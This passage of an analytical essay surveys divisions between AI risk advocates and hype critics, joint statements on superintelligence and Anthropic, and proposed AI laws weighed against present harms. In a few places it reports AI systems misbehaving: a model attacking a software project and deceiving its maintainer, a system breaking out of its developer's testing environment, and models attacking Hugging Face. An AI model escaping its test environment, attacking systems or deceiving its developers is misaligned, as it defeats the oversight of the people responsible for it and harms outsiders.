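| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) |

The study's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. It also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. These figures imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the two fields, so 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83.1%, stayed within one field. If these researchers had chosen partners regardless of field, the share would have been about half.

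The calculation works only if every author in it counts as either safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller must have left out the authors who had published on both subjects or assigned each of them to a side. Their wording suggests that they left them out. The 83.1% figure is good evidence that specialists mostly work with others in their own field, but it is much weaker evidence about the authors who had published on both, who make up the other half of the repeat authors.

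Roytburg and Miller also write that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the connections between the fields, which makes the link look fragile, but their detailed results rank authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so a few prolific people connect most of this network regardless of how it is split into two groups.

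A third measure shows a weaker divide. Roytburg and Miller counted the pairs of researchers who were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. These made up 23.6% of pairs within safety, 15% of pairs within ethics, and 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field. Ethics researchers were, if anything, slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

Roytburg and Miller measured a real gap between two research specialities, but these overlap only partly with risk advocates and hype critics. The labels are rough, with safety keywords that include "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules) and ethics keywords that include "copyright". Many people who study jailbreaking don't expect AI to kill anyone, and someone who removes bias from a model may not think AI is oversold. One keyword from the other list is also enough for the mixed label. The data come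 only from conferences, so they leave out journals, preprints and company reports.

Researchers who would never write a paper together might still sign a joint statement, because signing takes a minute and requires agreement on only a few sentences, while a paper requires months of agreement about methods.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed, including Bengio and Musk. Gebru, Bender and colleagues liked some of the letter's proposals but not its reasons for them. The critics and the signatories might have agreed on a list of demands, but the letter put its reasons first.

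Laboratories did not pause, and the 2023 letter calling for them to do so may have hurt the people it was meant to help. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls thinking the letter was deeply flawed and not signing it, but being glad it existed, which he now considers a mistake. Opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about future AI, claiming they all must have wanted a pause in 2023, though he says most did not. He also thinks it weakened the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which followed two months later.

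This is a blogger's impression, and nobody has measured the damage, but it fits how critics use the charge of safetyism. Hobart and Huber published their essay within weeks of the letter. A demand to stop, even for six months, is easier to present as a refusal of trade-offs than a sentence about priorities is.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the same institute tried again with a much shorter text. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". An introduction listed several concerns, including lost jobs, lost freedom, national security and extinction, so people could sign because of any one of them.

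The result was a much stranger group of signatories than the pause letter had. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Other signatories include evangelical leaders, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The call had 32,214 signatures by the time Mowshowitz wrote about it.

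Some signatories of the statement sounded more like critics of AI hype than risk advocates. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said he wanted AI tools that cure diseases, and asked whether AI also needed to "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". To him, superintelligence meant what large technology companies were already doing. Yudkowsky would probably not define it that way, but signing the statement didn't require them to agree on a definition.

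A poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. According to Transformer, the 64% is made up of 34% who would allow superhuman AI once it was shown to be safe and 30% who would never allow it. The second group's position is stricter than the statement's and closer to what critics mean by safetyism, though people may oppose superhuman AI for reasons unrelated to safety.

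Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed, based on the 5%, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that, because the other 95% would include anyone who was unsure and anyone who would be happy with a race under stricter rules. The institute also had an obvious interest in the result because it campaigns for a ban, although its finding that few people want no regulation is easy to believe.

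The best objections to the statement concern how a ban would work, which it left out. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued that any practical version "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping everyone in the world would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. Thiel has a similar fear. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a child labour ban is far easier to enforce. He is right, since an inspector can see a child in a factory.

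Dean Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for a permanent ban on superintelligence. He objected to the condition about proving safety because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. The condition shows that the signatories are willing to accept superintelligence one day. Kokotajlo was surprised by Ball's objection, and guessed that the statement's drafters had included the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

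One of Mowshowitz's readers made the charge of safetyism more directly, asking whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. The question is fair, because the ban would never end if "broad scientific consensus" required nearly every scientist to be certain. Mowshowitz, who signed, reads the phrase less strictly. He doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and wants the risk to be very low but "not zero", because never building one would also have serious downsides. Other signatories may well want a higher standard, and the wording allows both readings.

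No ban followed, though in September 2026 Sanders promised a bill that would include one. The coalition lasted. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI, has endorsements from the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, but also from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. Even without superintelligence, most of these groups had reason to worry about how AI would affect their members' jobs and children.

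### Common ground between two forecasts

A smaller alliance in November 2025 went into much more detail. The forecast *AI 2027*, published that April, describes how AI could take over within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They had previously written mostly about present-day AI, in a project called *AI Snake Oil*.

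*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points on which contributors to the two works agree. They met at a workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, but to their surprise found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought them together to write down what they agreed on.

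Everyone in the group thought that developers of frontier models should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during and after training, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. They agreed that nobody knows how to align AI reliably, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, which people who treat safety as sacred would be unlikely to endorse.

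They still disagreed about the longer run. The *AI 2027* authors thought that within a decade, AI would more likely than not be able to do virtually everything people can. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Unlike Kapoor and Narayanan, the *AI 2027* authors thought solving alignment would eventually be essential, because they expected other ways of controlling AI to fail as it became superhuman.

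Neither side had to move towards the other's forecast in the text, which Asterisk published. An audit is useful if AI is about to become uncontrollable, and also if a company is exaggerating what its product can do. Probably only some policies are useful under both forecasts. A long halt to AI development makes sense if catastrophe is close but is mostly a waste otherwise, and the list of 11 points doesn't include one.

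### The statement against Anthropic

The widest of these alliances so far formed against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, when the company was about to sell shares to the public. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for "self-serving regulation" and used its safe image to attract investors and staff. It ends by calling on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power".

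Risk advocates who signed include Hendrycks, Tegmark, Soares and Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising AI hype, also signed, as did opponents of caution such as Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Other signatories include Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and the programmer George Hotz. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything."

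The statement's wording made this possible. It says that Anthropic warns of losing control of AI, not that the warning is right, so someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can sign it and accuse the company of hypocrisy. The phrase "self-serving regulation" can also be read in more than one way. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety complained that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. An accelerationist could take the phrase to mean what Sacks meant in 2025, that the company wanted rules to hold back its rivals.

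Critics could also want opposite things from Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026) criticizes the company's leaders for not acting as if they believed their own warnings. The leaders say they can't stop the race but can at least run it more safely than others. Soares isn't sure whether that justifies building the technology, but he thinks anyone who builds it for that reason must do everything possible to change the situation that forces the race. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says the company has always paid too much attention to future catastrophe and should have worried more about harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Khlaaf might well be less satisfied with Anthropic if it did what Soares wants.

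The psychologist Steven Pinker signed the statement, but five days after it appeared he published an attack on predictions of AI doom, so we can infer little about someone's view of extinction from their signature. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI releases biological weapons and kills the survivors with drones. Pinker says he has doubted such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He notes that Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away.

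The joke about the date is a weak refutation, because the killing in the passage Pinker quotes happens in mid-2030, and he acknowledges that the authors' median dates were later than 2027. By November 2025, three of them had medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. But signing the statement is consistent with writing the essay. Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and a person can think a company is misleading investors about safety without thinking its product will kill them.

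The share sale still went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the largest amount ever, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Within a week the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, who agreed that the company was behaving badly but not on what it should be made to do.

### An argument borrowed to oppose regulation

Torres also signed the statement. Earlier, in September 2026, the libertarian magazine Reason had used Torres's work to argue against the AI safety movement.

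The work concerns what Torres calls TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that expect technology to transform humanity, mostly for the better. Torres and Gebru argue that people who build advanced AI and people who fear it share this background, and Torres calls their quarrel a "narcissism of small differences". In this view, risk advocates want a slowdown only until they believe engineers have solved alignment, and will then join the race. Torres objects to superintelligence itself as an inherently Western and colonial project, and blames capitalism as well as TESCREAL.

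Reason's Matthew Petti adopts the diagnosis and draws a libertarian conclusion. He argues that the shared belief in superintelligence leads both regulators and company leaders to want AI in the hands of a few, and that a ban on uncontrolled research would keep the public from understanding AI and using it to defend themselves. He cites the happier ending of *AI 2027* as evidence of where this leads. In that ending, the American government forces the laboratories to merge, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. But describing a scenario is not the same as recommending it, and that ending would alarm many risk advocates too.

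Häggström thinks Torres has a point about the sociology of the field, since the heads of the leading laboratories signed warnings about AI and kept racing to develop it. He objects that Gebru and Torres link the movements at length to eugenics and other discredited ideas, which doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Dismissing the risk because of those links would be the genetic fallacy again. Petti does better when he asks whether AI could really outdo people at every kind of task, and whether being smarter would be enough to overcome human resistance. These questions don't depend on the TESCREAL critique, and their answers affect how likely a catastrophe is.

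Torres's criticism is also hard to reconcile with the charge of safetyism. If risk advocates are eager to build superintelligence as soon as it seems safe enough, they are not refusing trade-offs. An opponent of regulation would have trouble accusing the same person of both wanting this technology too much and being unable to accept any risk from it.

### Refusing both partners

Some hype critics reject both sides. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine that the United States had left drones almost unregulated and paid eccentric bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and use drones to exterminate humanity. Meanwhile, drones would be hitting passenger jets, and the experienced aviation engineers who could have prevented it would be out of work.

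In reality, officials regulated drones through a long, dull process run by people who knew about aircraft. Greenwood wants the same for AI, and distrusts risk advocates partly because they live in the same houses and go to the same parties as the people they are supposed to check. Greenwood thinks this makes them poor watchdogs, even if they are sincere. Greenwood is equally opposed to leaving the industry alone, which is what causes the problem in the drone story.

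The point about social ties is good and applies to any field where inspectors and companies hire from the same small group. The dog comparison is less convincing, because nobody has seen a dog begin to grow thumbs, but an AI model has already attacked a real software project and deceived its maintainer. Aviation experts could also estimate the danger from drones by studying collisions with aircraft. Specialists in ordinary product safety might do better than risk advocates on chatbots and scams, but they have no comparable record on losing control of AI.

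### What an alliance costs

Risk advocates have their own reasons to be wary of allies. Ben Landau-Taylor, in a Palladium essay on the failed strategy of "doomers", thinks that other factions have taken advantage of the doomers' reputation. By his account, risk advocates had the most sophisticated arguments and the endorsement of famous scientists, so people with smaller concerns began to call their own causes "AI safety". The original group switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name that no other group would want to use, but hardly anyone adopted it.

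Landau-Taylor blames the movement's lack of a programme. Some members want laws requiring models to pass safety tests, while others think such tests create false confidence. They also disagree about whether to keep the West ahead of China or seek a treaty with it. He writes that members share only a belief that "Something Must Be Done", and that this lets opportunists, including the AI laboratories, use the movement's money and recruits.

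His account of the names is plausible, since people now use "AI safety" for everything from chatbot politeness to human extinction. But he gives no example of a law that another faction passed by borrowing the authority of risk advocates, which would be the real test. Risk advocates also borrow influence from their allies. The Future of Life Institute has scientists, but unions and churches have millions of members, and politicians are more likely to notice the members.

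Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for seeking more such allies. It describes a march in San Francisco in March 2026, where between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, protested against the AI race with signs that few passers-by would have understood. Weeks later somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and many people online cheered. The essay treats both events as signs that risk advocates had failed to give a public angry about AI anything to join.

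Its remedy is for risk advocates to take up everyday concerns such as jobs, surveillance, data centres and children's safety. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, calls these the "symptoms" and says that the disease is unaccountable billionaires gathering power. In a poll that the essay cites, extinction came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group, so it may need a coalition to get a hearing at all. (The Future of Life Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher, and has been building coalitions of this kind.)

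The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He thinks risk advocates' best assets are their expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both. In his view, if AI safety becomes an "omnicause" that includes everybody's complaints, legislators may deal with the popular ones and ignore the risk of extinction. McCoy replies that Congress will pass some AI legislation regardless, and that it will reflect the demands of the people who took part.

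Transformer's readers raised other objections. One thought the proposed alliances leaned so far left that they could turn AI risk into a partisan issue, which would be useless while the right was in power. Another argued that unemployment is a governance problem rather than a safety one, and that it makes no sense to put "the most impacted" first when extinction would affect everyone equally. A third did not object to the plan but doubted the movement could carry it out, because newcomers who don't accept predictions of doom are "made to feel crazy or ostracized".

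A popular campaign is also harder to control than a group of experts. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to reach the public. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Such a remark could help critics who call risk advocates fanatics. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

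In the first half of 2026, American states enacted many more laws on companion chatbots than on frontier models. This is some evidence for McCoy's view that legislators respond to worries voters already have. It supports Leicht's fear at least as much, since a company could obey every chatbot law while building superintelligence.

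## Rules built on extinction risk and rules built on present harms

Proposals for governing AI range from a ban on superintelligence, which has a great deal to do with human extinction, to rules about chatbots for children, which have little to do with it. Most fall somewhere in between. One can test how much a rule depends on the extinction narrative by assuming that the risk of extinction is close to zero and asking whether the rule's benefits would still outweigh its drawbacks. The rules below are ordered roughly from hardest to easiest to defend on that assumption.

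Most of the American rules are still proposals. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress convenes in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

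### Banning superintelligence

Sanders produced his promised bill about two weeks after Coxon resigned. As Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), it would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The 2025 statement on superintelligence had proposed a ban only until scientists agreed that the technology was safe and the public wanted it. The bill has no such conditions, so it comes closest to treating safety as sacred. But Congress could repeal it, and someone who thinks disaster is almost certain could support it after weighing the trade-offs.

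If the risk of extinction were near zero, people might still want a ban to protect jobs or to stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, but there are milder remedies for those problems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists several that Anthropic has proposed, including wage insurance and a larger social safety net. These would help people who lost work without requiring society to give up whatever superintelligence could do for medicine.

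The harm from a needless ban would depend on why the risk was low. If nobody can build superintelligence, a ban forbids something that would never have existed, and most of the harm would come from enforcement. If superintelligence is possible and would be safe, the ban could prevent it from saving millions of lives. A hype critic therefore has less reason to object than an accelerationist, although both think extinction is unlikely. Enforcement could do a lot of harm in either case, because nobody knows exactly which model would cross the line, so officials would probably have to stop research well short of it.

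### Blocking or delaying training

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named three risks: losing control of AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The last two would be good reasons for caution even if extinction were impossible. On 30 November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026).

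The law would apply to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks whenever they started to train it or use it internally, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Parekh writes in *AI* (2026) that government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block a release or stop a training run. It could also block any model that had become more capable without matching gains in safety and security.

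In the newest part of his plan, Amodei recommends that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to improve its successors. Companies increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones, and he fears that this could accelerate out of control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The company has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

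A simple example shows what such a wait would cost. Suppose a company's current model lets its researchers work twice as fast as they could without AI, and a new one would let them work 2.5 times as fast. In a 90-day wait, they use the old model and get through 180 days' worth of unaided work. With the new model, the same work would have taken 72 days, so the wait has cost them 18 days. In general,

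time lost = *W* × (1 − *s*₀/*s*₁),

where *W* is the length of the wait, *s*₀ is the researchers' speed with the old model and *s*₁ is their speed with the new one. If the new model made them ten times as fast as they would be without AI, the same 90-day wait would cost 72 days.

The wait therefore delays little progress if AI speeds up AI research only a little, and much more if it speeds it up a lot, which is when Amodei thinks people will need the time. A critic of AI hype who expects slow progress should not mind the wait much. An accelerationist who expects fast and harmless progress has a better objection, because the wait would delay every generation of models without any benefit.

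Without the risk of losing control of AI, the waiting period would have little purpose. The power to block a release would still be useful against a model that could help terrorists make a weapon. There would be less reason to stop a training run, though it could still prevent thieves from stealing a dangerous model before its release.

Amodei can't fairly be accused of refusing trade-offs. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and writes that people can never reduce the risks "to precisely zero". Some risk advocates criticise him for accepting too much danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

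The SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, contains similar powers. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to deal directly with AI that improves itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Apart from emergency orders to halt, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is a long delay if Amodei is right that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and it suggests that the bill was not written in panic.

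Limits on speed are also hard to define. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing, which means choosing how fast AI development goes, from a pause, which halts it. But he thinks nobody yet knows how pacing would work, and that until somebody settles on a mechanism, opponents will keep accusing its supporters of wanting things they don't.

### Approval before release

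Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but would not regulate training. Independent organisations would test the models. Schiff introduced it the same week the SAFE AI Act draft appeared. An older bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would also require tests before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would make developers above a set level of computing power submit their models to a Department of Energy programme.

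Requiring approval for AI models before release could make sense even without any risk of extinction. Regulators already approve drugs and aircraft before anyone can sell them, because a bad one can kill many people before a court hears a complaint. The same reasoning would apply to a new model that could help thousands of criminals break into hospitals. But approval would be a heavy burden for little gain if models mostly produced wrong answers and dull writing. The case for it therefore depends heavily on evidence about misuse, such as Epoch's finding that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws.

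Delays would also cost companies money. A drug stays the same for decades once it is on the market, but companies update AI models constantly, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. Requiring approval for every change could delay fixes to a model's safeguards, while exempting small changes would let a company make a large change in several steps.

AI developers may face government oversight even without the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration has a framework for reviewing models before release, which is voluntary on paper. In August, five Democratic senators complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten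 Gillibrand, 2026).

A related bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers models already in use. Introduced in July by a Democrat and a Republican, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Being able to shut down a model is sensible whether it is acting against its developers or leaking customers' bank details.

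### Testing, disclosure and incident reports

The frontier laws that governments have passed are much milder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents.

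The European Union's AI Act has a broader purpose. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include large-scale threats to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so the justification for these rules doesn't depend on extinction risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

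The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, would set up federal evaluations but no binding safety standards. The July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) set its threshold for catastrophe at about the level of the earlier state laws, closer to a large industrial accident than to extinction. Some of the bill's supporters also pointed to recent events. In a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, the Republican Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

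The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would do little more than gather information. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors without human help, and let CAISI ask companies for their own figures. Even people who think self-improvement is a myth would have reason to support this, since the figures could prove them right.

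Disclosure may be too weak if the danger is great. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the California law "falls far short" of protecting the public from catastrophe. A company can publish a poor safety plan and follow it faithfully. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.002% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion.

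People who don't fear extinction also support stronger versions of these rules. In September 2026, ARI sent the Senate a letter asking for binding standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI 2026). Its co-signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as the Future of Life Institute. The letter warned of "plausibly existential risks" and also complained that companies had released products that endanger their users.

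### Incident reporting from both sides

Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on finding, investigating and reporting incidents. The rule then costs $50 million a year. (The figures in this example are only illustrations.)

Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely might put the chance of extinction at 1% a year, which means 80 million expected deaths a year. If reports let other companies fix a dangerous fault in time, and that cut the chance by one part in a thousand, the rule would save 80,000 expected lives a year at $625 each, a cost that few public health programmes match.

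Someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero has to justify the same $50 million by the ordinary accidents that reporting would prevent. If AI incidents do $1 billion of damage a year, reporting would pay for itself by preventing 5% of it. That seems possible, because the same fault can affect many customers at once, and companies that hear about it can check their own systems. But it is far from certain, and the money would be wasted if nobody read the reports.

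Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about present harms might both vote for mandatory reporting, but they would want different reports. The first would want to hear about an unreleased model that deceived its developers, even if nobody was hurt, while the second would want to hear about a released product that rejected qualified tenants or encouraged a teenager to self-harm. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly suits the first person. For example, it covers injuries from a loss of control and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, but it doesn't cover discrimination. The European definition suits the second person better because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

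Reporting rules can also backfire. If a company has to report any problem it finds, it may stop looking for problems. This would matter most to someone who fears catastrophe, since one of the missing reports might have warned of it. Requiring independent tests as well would make it harder for the company to avoid discovering problems, but would cost more.

### Liability

Tort law lets people sue whoever injures them through carelessness or, in many cases, by selling a defective product. It already applies to AI companies and doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms an outsider.

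Liability works better for small disasters than for large ones, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, or 1% of its value. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. For someone who thinks extinction risk is near zero, this weakness hardly matters, and liability may be a good substitute for many of the rules above.

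Amodei wants AI companies to be subject to both legislation and liability. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that liability alone won't ensure safety. This counts a little against the theory that he wants regulation for Anthropic's benefit, since companies that lobby for rules often hope for immunity in return.

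### Discrimination, fraud and children's chatbots

Many harm-focused rules are older than modern AI. American law forbids employers to discriminate by race, whether a manager or a program makes the decision, and forbids fraud by any method. Newer laws deal with problems that AI has made worse. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI.

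California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with talk of suicide and to remind children every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. Congress is considering a similar bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require protective design and settings for parents (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026).

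None of these rules would change if the risk of extinction fell to zero. They could still be safetyist in the original sense, since Haidt and Lukianoff were writing about adults who overprotect the young. A law that kept teenagers away from all chatbots, whatever the benefits, would fit their definition better than one that required a company to report an escaped model.

Schiff sponsored both this bill and the MONITOR Act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026), he wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years, and that Congress had already failed on social media. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes Senator Maria Cantwell's outline for a law, which also covers both catastrophic risks and other harms. These are only two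 legislators, but concern about catastrophe hasn't stopped either from working on present harms.

| Rule | Examples | Case for it if extinction risk is near zero | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders's bill | Very weak | Proposed |
| Power to block or delay training | Amodei's plan, SAFE AI Act | Weak for the waiting period, moderate for theft and misuse | Outline and discussion draft |
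| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Good only if models greatly help attackers | Introduced; the White House reviews models informally |
| Testing, disclosure and incident reports | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU AI Act | Good, with more attention to ordinary harms | In force in California and the EU; New York follows in January 2027 |
| Liability | Tort law, SAFE AI Act | Stronger than if extinction is likely | Tort law in force; the new liability is only a draft |
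| Discrimination, fraud and children's chatbots | Civil rights law, SB 243, SAFE KIDS Act | Unchanged | Many laws in force; SAFE KIDS Act introduced |

### Is existing law enough?

In September 2026 Trump wrote that his administration would look for "BAD" in AI and could do so "very easily, with our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Lina Khan, a critic of large technology companies who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". She said law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products.

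Lind treats this unlikely agreement as a sign that existing law, with some changes, is adequate. He thinks supporters of comprehensive AI laws wrongly regard AI as one technology, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. On this view, a medical regulator should judge an AI that reads X-rays, and a banking regulator should judge one that approves loans. He is also sceptical of self-regulation, because most of the successful examples its supporters give come from industries such as video games, where mistakes do little harm.

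The sector approach has advantages. A model that sometimes invents facts may be fine for planning dinner but dangerous for prescribing drugs, and a medical regulator knows how to tell whether a tool helps patients. The approach also avoids burdening a harmless product just because it uses a powerful model.

But Khan and Trump agree less than Lind suggests. Khan also wrote that "we can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", which allows for new rules. Trump's administration has not relied on the courts alone either, since it reviews models before release and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

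Lind's headline compares talk of AI extinction to a panic over Covid, and the line below it reads "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". Covid was a real danger, so the comparison works better as a warning about bad rules than as evidence that the threat from AI is imaginary. The beach closures that Paresky criticised show why emergency rules should have review or expiry dates. But the early weeks of the epidemic are also evidence against waiting, because infections doubled every few days while governments were deciding what to do.

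The most serious problem with regulating by sector is that a model may do harm before it enters any sector. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. Nobody was using them to treat patients or approve loans, so no medical or banking regulator had a reason to inspect them. Criminal law doesn't fit the case well either, because American computer crime law mostly requires that a person meant to break in, and perhaps nobody did. Hugging Face could sue, but only after the damage. Regulation therefore needs both rules about particular uses and some way of checking the most capable models while they are still in the laboratory. Lind's approach would be enough if those models could not do serious damage from inside a laboratory.

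### Accountability first

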